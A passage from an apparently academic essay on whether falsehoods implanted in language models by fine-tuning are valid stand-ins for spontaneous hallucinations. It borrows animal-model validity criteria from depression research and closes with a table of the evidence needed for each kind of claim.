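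Similar behaviour is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Amphetamine makes animals press a lever faster for rewarding brain stimulation, and antidepressants strengthen this effect. One animal model's claim to face validity was based on this finding. Willner rejected the claim, partly because the antidepressants appear to strengthen the effect by slowing the liver's breakdown of amphetamine, so that more of it reaches the brain. A fine-tuned language model and an ordinary one could likewise give the same wrong answer for unrelated reasons.

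To show that two falsehoods share a mechanism, researchers should at least intervene on the proposed cause in both, find the same specific change, and rule out the main rival explanation. Kaplan and colleagues' work makes interference a good candidate for why ordinary models confuse similar names, but it does not establish that interference is the cause, because they varied the similarity of names only during fine-tuning.

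A false belief might also form differently in pretraining than in fine-tuning, yet work the same way once formed. Willner's three types of validity don't neatly separate how a belief forms from how it works. Belzung and Lemoine, in *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders*, refine them into five, with separate criteria for how a disorder develops and for its mechanism.

Agreement between different methods is also evidence that a finding generalises. Ward suggests building the same kind of model organism with several independent training pipelines and giving more weight to behaviour that appears in all of them. Synthetic documents, example answers and DPO can all implant beliefs, but they are only partly independent because researchers usually apply each of them to a finished model.

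A remedy tested on induced falsehoods will carry over to spontaneous ones only if both respond to it in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) calls this kind of stand-in a surrogate and distinguishes it from an exemplar, which represents a wider class.

A single remedy that works on both is weak evidence of this, as one of Willner's examples illustrates. The drug reserpine makes animals' eyelids droop and their temperature fall, and the older antidepressants reverse both effects. But as a test for antidepressants, this reversal missed newer ones, such as mianserin and trazodone, and wrongly picked out antihistamines and LSD. Willner also compared the drugs' potency in the test with their potency in patients and found rank correlations of 0.48 and 0.43 in two datasets, neither statistically significant.

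Researchers could make the same comparison for falsehoods. They would try several remedies on both kinds, including some they expect to fail, and check whether the remedies rank similarly in effectiveness.

Self-distillation protected old facts when Kaplan and colleagues taught a model new ones, so a developer who is fine-tuning on new facts has good reason to try it. That result doesn't justify expecting self-distillation to reduce guesses about strangers' birthdays, because the model never knew those dates.

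Whether a remedy for a falsehood works can depend on what else the model has learned, as well as on the falsehood itself. *On model organisms*, an essay comparing AI research with biology, notes that laboratory mice with cancer are typically young and otherwise healthy, while human patients are often old and have weak immune systems. Similarly, a model with an implanted belief has usually learned the truth beforehand. A remedy that works by reviving that knowledge would fail in a model that had only ever learned the false claim.

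### From hallucinations to fine-tuned models

Inference in the other direction has an advantage because a fine-tuned model starts out as an ordinary one and keeps most of what it had learned unless the new training changes it. We can therefore expect the cake model to go on guessing birthdays, and an existing mechanism to survive light fine-tuning. The entity signals that Ferrando and colleagues found in a base model still controlled refusals in the chat model.

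Even so, researchers need to check whether SDF has damaged the signal that normally stops a model from guessing. Nutter and colleagues found that SDF made a finished model worse at telling real entities from invented ones.

Findings about hallucinations support far fewer conclusions about the falsehoods that fine-tuning adds. Comparing a model's repeated answers to a question can expose a guess, which tends to vary, but not an implanted belief, which stays the same. Training a model to decline when it lacks information also targets only guesses. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own manuals would therefore have to test either method on falsehoods that fine-tuning added.

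Researchers need to measure the rate of false statements before fine-tuning as well as after it. A fine-tuned model repeats some falsehoods it produced before the training, and a researcher who counts these as induced will overstate the effect of the training.

### Would strict standards stop useful work?

One could object that few experiments would meet these standards, because labelled spontaneous lies are rare, and that researchers would have to abandon methods they are already learning from. Mook warned that a misplaced concern with external validity can lead people to dismiss good research. Willner's results lend the objection some support, because no animal model of depression scored more than five out of nine on his admittedly rough scale.

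The standard of evidence should depend on the claim and on what people will do with it. Willner accepted that a poor model of depression might still be a suitable screening test for drugs, since a screening test has to meet different criteria. A probe trained on implanted beliefs may be good enough to choose which answers a person should read first. A developer who wants to use it to certify that a model is not lying needs far better evidence. *Narrow finetuning is different*, an essay by researchers who use the method, similarly advises judging an experiment's limitations against its purpose.

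When researchers can't get direct evidence, they can still publish a conditional claim. For example, they could say that a detector would miss 56.5% of spontaneous falsehoods if, within each subtype, it missed induced and spontaneous falsehoods at the same rate. Others can then test that condition.

| Claim about spontaneous falsehoods | Evidence needed from induced cases | Evidence needed from spontaneous cases |
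|---|---|---|
| It can happen | One well-controlled case | A reason to think ordinary training can supply the cause |
| A detector works | Error rates for each subtype, if there is no direct test | A test on labelled examples, or the share of each subtype and evidence that origin makes no difference within it |
| The mechanism is the same | An intervention with a specific, predicted effect | The same effect from the same intervention, with the main rival explanation ruled out |
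| A remedy helps | The effects of several remedies, including some that fail | A similar order of effectiveness, without serious harm to other abilities |
| It happens at a given rate | None | A representative sample of real use, checked against the facts |
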